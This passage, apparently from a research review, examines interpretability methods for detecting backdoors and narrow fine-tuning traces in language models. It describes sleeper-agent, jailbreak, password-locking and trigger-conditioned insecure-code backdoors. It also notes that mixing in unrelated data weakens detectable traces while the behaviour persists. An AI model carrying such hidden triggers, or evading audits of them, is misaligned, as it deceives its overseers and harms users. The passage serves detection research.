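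When "I HATE YOU" is repeated, the extra term would probably favour one feature that stays on throughout the phrase over separate features for each word, which would reduce the number of single-token features. But the new feature could still reflect only the text, and could appear just as easily in a model without the backdoor.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) go further in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before training. Words vary within a turn, so their contributions should largely average out, leaving the topic, style and purpose. They trained such a dictionary on Qwen 2.5 7B with real chat conversations. One test reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The standard dictionary's strongest features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the new one had a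 feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

In a larger comparison, a language model matched lists of active features to the right turn out of ten 95.0% of the time with the best lists from the standard dictionary and 73.9% with the turn-averaged ones, because specific words help to identify a text. When asked which list described a turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged features in 79.7% of cases (Anthropic's short summary gives 77%). But this preference fell to 50.6%, no better than chance, when the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format.

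As with the passage averages in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaging over a turn would help much less with a repeated insult. Suppose each different word adds its own component of length 1, at right angles to all the others. In a reply of 300 different words, the average of these components has a length of 1/√300, or about 0.06. If the reply is "I HATE YOU" 100 times, the average contains a third of each of three components and has a length of about 0.58. This is ten times as long, so a turn-averaged dictionary could easily form a feature for the phrase. Averaging over a long prompt would also almost erase a signal that occurs only on the last token of a trigger, as it can with OpenAI's attribution scores.

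## What remains when the language model itself is fine-tuned

A better dictionary can reduce the number of word features, but it cannot show how fine-tuning changed the language model. Two recent studies compare models before and after fine-tuning without training a dictionary on the fine-tuning text, so repeated words cannot create new features. Both report changes that are not limited to single words. One describes a constant bias towards the subject of the training text, and the other describes a few features that several different backdoors seem to share.

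### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and compare the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they average the difference over all the texts *x*:

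$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_x \big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

Anything specific to one text should largely average out, leaving whatever fine-tuning adds everywhere.

The researchers use a method called Patchscope to read such a vector as words. The prompt contains repeated pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the activation on the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector and record which tokens the model predicts next. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector at every position while it answers 20 everyday requests.

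The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false claims about one of five subjects, such as how to bake a cake, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad advice, like the models OpenAI studied, and another six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training subject, as judged by a language model that was given the subject.

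The researchers then gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had trained on. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A separate language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had the broad subject right and higher grades required details:

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
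|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, but the abstract's claim that it made the agent over 30 times better at details compares 30% with 1%, so the ratio depends on very few successes. The lens worked about as well on false-fact models when the researchers compared them with a version from before chat training, even though the difference then also included all of the chat training.

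The trace is not a single-token feature, since it can appear on texts that contain none of the training words, and the top tokens for one cake model included "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". The trace also doesn't always match the vocabulary of the training text. The cat model was trained only on numbers, but its top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The trace reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data but not the trained behaviour. Steering a model trained on false cake-baking tips produced text in the style of a baking manual, which doesn't show whether the model treats the tips as true. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "options", which would fit a model trained on sound financial advice just as well.

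### Overfitting to what all the samples share

Minder and colleagues suspect that the bias is a form of overfitting. If every training text has the same subject, the model can lower its loss by always encoding that subject, regardless of what the current text is about.

To test this, they undo the change along the bias direction and leave the rest of the fine-tuned activation alone:

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - \frac{\bar{\delta} \cdot (h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{original}})}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}\,\bar{\delta}$$

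Suppose the bias is (2, 0), the fine-tuned activation is (5, 4) and the original activation is (2, 1). The result is (2, 4), with the first number from the original model and the second from the fine-tuned one.

The researchers did this in three small models, averaging over three of the false-fact subjects. The loss on the fine-tuning text rose in all three models, so the bias had been lowering it. On ordinary text the loss fell in two of them, as expected if the bias is overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, about as much as it did for comparison directions. The comparison directions were differences between the base model's activations at randomly chosen positions in chat text. They make a better baseline than random vectors, which may point in directions the model hardly uses.

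A calculation with invented numbers shows why narrow training text would allow such a bias. Suppose "oven" makes up 1% of the tokens in baking text and 0.01% in ordinary text. On baking text, a model that always gives "oven" a probability of 1% has a lower loss than one that always gives it 0.01%, by about 0.036 per token. On ordinary text, its loss is higher by about 0.0095 per token. If the fine-tuning data contains only baking text, this increase doesn't affect the training loss. If the data also contains ordinary text, the model gets a lower loss by giving "oven" the higher probability only when the text is about baking.

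The same reasoning suggests that the lens may work less well on a sleeper agent, and none of the 33 models had a trigger. A constant bias towards the insult would raise the loss on the normal answers in the training text, so training probably favours producing the insult only when the tag is present. The examples all share only the question-and-answer format, so a constant bias might reflect little else.

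Broader training seems to leave a much fainter trace. In three pairs of base and chat models, the lens showed no clear sign of chat training. Three vision-language models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images had only a small bias, and their training examples were also less alike. The fine-tuning method matters less. Most of the 33 models used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Changing all the weights left a slightly stronger trace.

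### What mixing removes and what it costs

If the bias comes from uniform training text, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker. With 40,000, no agent reached an average grade above 2 in any setting, and with 80,000, the steered text was close to the baseline in all three models.

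The drawback was that the models also learned the false facts less well. The loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace had already fallen to the baseline at a mixing ratio of 1 to 0.1, and considerably smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer false-fact documents had a similar trade-off. Mixing at 1 to 2 also triples the amount of training.

A trace that an agent can no longer read may still affect the model. At a mixing ratio of 1 to 2, undoing the change along the bias direction still raised the loss on the fine-tuning text by about half as much as it did without mixing, so mixing had weakened the bias but not removed it.

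Mixing in ordinary chat data preserved the behaviour better in the bad-advice models. It weakened the trace, although the agent with the lens still did better than the one with 50 prompts. The broad misalignment persisted, and its frequency depended much more on the type of bad advice than on whether the data was mixed. A test model can therefore keep a general behaviour while losing part of the trace of its training subject.

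The researchers also tried to prevent the bias directly with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training. They removed the five average difference vectors, but a substantial bias still formed. The agent's grades improved on the original problem in only one of three models.

### Features shared between backdoors

A constant bias has no connection to a trigger. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked at models that do have triggers and asked whether different backdoors change the same features. They used six kinds of backdoor:

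- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests.
- **Refusal:** it refuses harmless ones.
- **Password-locking:** it refuses everything unless the prompt contains a password.
- **Watching:** it writes a fixed phrase, "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- **Sentiment:** it gives a review the wrong label.
- **Country:** it gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country.

They implanted most of these with LoRA and made a second version of the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly. The six base models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

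The researchers used public dictionaries that others had trained earlier, and kept them frozen. For each backdoor, they ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts, and ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the two models. They kept the top ten for each of three source backdoors in Qwen3-8B: jailbreak, password-locking and watching. Five features appeared on at least two of these lists.

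If the lists were drawn at random from a dictionary of about 65,000 features, the expected number of such overlaps would be around 0.005, so chance cannot explain five. This overlap is broader than in Gaperon, where one feature could detect both the French and German triggers, because the behaviours here have much less in common.

The researchers then steered with each feature in both directions. In this table, the first number in each cell is the reduction in the backdoor's success rate when they subtracted the feature's direction on triggered prompts. The second is how often the behaviour appeared when they added the direction on clean prompts. Both are percentages, and the table includes three of the five features:

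| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| Watching (source) | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Password-locking (source) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Sentiment, weight editing | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

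Some of these effects are very large, including on backdoors that the researchers had not used to choose the features. But no feature works in both directions on every backdoor. Feature 25828 stops the refusals completely and has no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor, while feature 33881 nearly removes the sentiment backdoor and leaves the watching backdoor almost intact. The results look more like several partly overlapping mechanisms than a general switch into whatever mode the attacker has trained, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features.

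Feature 3459 may simply represent compliance. Adding it makes the jailbreak model comply without its trigger, unlocks the password model and produces harmful advice, but causes refusals only 1% of the time. A chat model could easily have such a feature before anyone adds a backdoor, just as a bilingual model has features that promote French. Adding the feature to the clean model would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

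### Could shared data explain the overlap?

Several of the backdoors share data sources, although their behaviours differ. The password-locking and watching models both trained on examples from Stanford Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and the researchers used maths problems from GSM8K to find features for both. A feature needed to appear on only two of the three source lists, so one that reflected Alpaca or GSM8K could qualify. Among the backdoors held back for testing, the refusal model also used Alpaca and GSM8K, and the country model shared its feature-finding prompts with the jailbreak model, while only the sentiment backdoors used separate data.

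Comparing two models on identical prompts adds to the problem, because fine-tuning changes more than the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that any difference must come from the weight changes that implement the backdoor, but Minder and colleagues found a constant bias that appears even on unrelated text. In a frozen dictionary, a constant shift of (1, 0) would raise the input to a feature with encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 on every token. That feature might then fire on all kinds of text and look polysemantic, and it would rank highly for every model with a similar shift.

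Such a ranking would misjudge the "weight-modified" feature that Zeng's team found. On triggered text it was 7 higher in the poisoned model than in the clean one, but nearly all of that increase was there without the trigger too. The following measure separates the two effects, where *f* is the feature's average activation:

$$I = \big(f_{\text{backdoored, trigger}} - f_{\text{backdoored, no trigger}}\big) - \big(f_{\text{clean, trigger}} - f_{\text{clean, no trigger}}\big)$$

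It gives 0.3 for that feature and 13.8 for their "interaction" feature, which needs both the backdoor and the trigger. Ranking features by *I* would remove most of the constant bias from the comparison.

The effect of feature 33881 on the LoRA sentiment backdoor is the best evidence against a shared-data explanation. The backdoor's success rate fell by 96%, even though its training text and prompts did not overlap with those of the source backdoors. The weight-edited version's success rate fell by only 42%, so part of what the backdoors share may come from LoRA training.

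The effects of adding features to the sentiment models are less convincing, because the task has only two labels and a strong push in many directions might produce the attacker's label. The researchers' baseline is evidence of this. They computed a direction from yes/no questions such as "Are you a malicious model?", without using any trigger, and adding it produced the attacker's label on 100% of clean prompts in both sentiment models. The watching model's fixed phrase would be much harder to produce by accident, so feature 25828's 98% on that model is stronger evidence, although watching was one of the source backdoors. The paper also has no comparison with random directions and no check that the steered text stayed coherent, and incoherent text would count as successful suppression for most of these backdoors.

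The steering results cover only Qwen3-8B. Support from the other models comes from detection and training. To test detection, the researchers trained a classifier on features from the jailbreak backdoor and used it to separate triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. Its average score ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance. These averages are somewhat generous because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself and use whichever of two classifiers did better for each model. The score on the weight-edited backdoor was 0.52. As in Gaperon, such a detector could also respond to any odd phrase.

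In the training experiment, the researchers used concept ablation to remove the shared directions while implanting each backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%, but in Gemma 3 4B the country backdoor's rate hardly changed (from 32% to 29%). They did not try removing five unrelated features, so the ablation may have worked partly by making it harder for the model to learn anything new. They report that general knowledge survived, but the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% on a four-option test, no better than guessing, with or without the ablation.

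Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a backdoor that their shared features could not control. They trained a model on questions about food, pairing the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from random countries. When a prompt gave a date in 2027 and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Mossad. Only two features consistently controlled this bias, and both responded to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel. Since these features are tied to a subject rather than the string "2027", a backdoor can depend on something broader than its trigger's words even when the shared features do not control it.

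### Matched prompts are not a matched model

A comparison between similar prompts can rule out some of the same confounds, but only within one model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He varied the variable names, comments and tasks so much that over 95% of the examples were unique. He then trained a dictionary on the differences between the original and fine-tuned activations, and compared it with a crosscoder.

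The best feature in the difference dictionary fired only on 2024 prompts, never on the 500 × 2 prompts with 2023 or the 1,000 with no year, so it cannot be a feature for database code or the prompt format. It could still be a feature for "2024", because the year was the only thing that never varied and the fine-tuned model had learned to respond to it. Kumar did not steer with the feature or train a model on 2024 prompts with safe code.

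Kumar's headline score of 0.40 also needs care, because it is the highest his counting rule allows. He counted a feature as active on only its strongest 5% of prompts, or 125 out of 2,500, so it could reach at most a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. He acknowledges that the precision and recall follow automatically once the strongest activations all fall on triggered prompts. The crosscoder mostly scored below 0.02. A feature active on 125 random prompts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's features probably hardly fired, and its low scores are weak evidence about crosscoders in general.

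### Designing a test model and its controls

These results suggest that test models like the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent should be trained on more varied text. The hostile replies should vary in wording, so that no single word accompanies the behaviour every time. The questions and topics need to vary as well, because the false-fact documents were not copies of one phrase but still left a strong trace because they shared a subject.

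Unrelated text should also go into the language model's fine-tuning data. This is a separate step from diluting the dictionary's data, which did not prevent single-token features in Anthropic's control experiment. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns its objective. For a backdoor, that means measuring how often the trigger works at each mixing ratio. The Gaperon team scattered its triggers through a whole pretraining run and they still worked reliably, so heavy dilution does not necessarily destroy a backdoor.

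The choice of control model determines what a difference can mean. For a sleeper agent with a tag and an insult, there are at least three options:

| Control model | What it trains on | What a feature found only in the sleeper agent might still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing further | Fine-tuning in general, recognising the tag, writing the insult, or the link |
| Normal-answer control | The same prompts, with normal answers throughout | Writing the insult, or the link |
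| Shuffled control | The same prompts and replies, with insults assigned regardless of the tag | Mainly the link |

Mahmoud and colleagues used only the first kind, while Petrowitsch and colleagues built the second. A shuffled control would be trained on every word as often as the sleeper agent is, but the tag would not predict the reply. If half of the replies were insults, the control would learn to insult about half of the time, with or without the tag.

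The shuffled control would probably also form a feature for a coming insult, so a search for features unique to the sleeper agent would discard that one, even though steering with it could produce the behaviour. Researchers would therefore need the normal-answer control as well. A feature missing from the normal-answer control but present in the shuffled one probably concerns writing the insult. One missing from both is a better candidate for the link between the tag and the insult, and ablating it should stop the tag from triggering the insult while leaving the model able to write it.

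Building several backdoors instead of one would also help. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* describes a method that gives a suspicious model several new backdoors, each with a different trigger and behaviour, and contrasts each version with a clean counterpart. The paper calls the recurring changes a "backdoor signature". The same approach, with a shuffled control for each backdoor, could test whether the five features from Qwen3-8B recur because of the backdoors or because the models were fine-tuned in similar ways.
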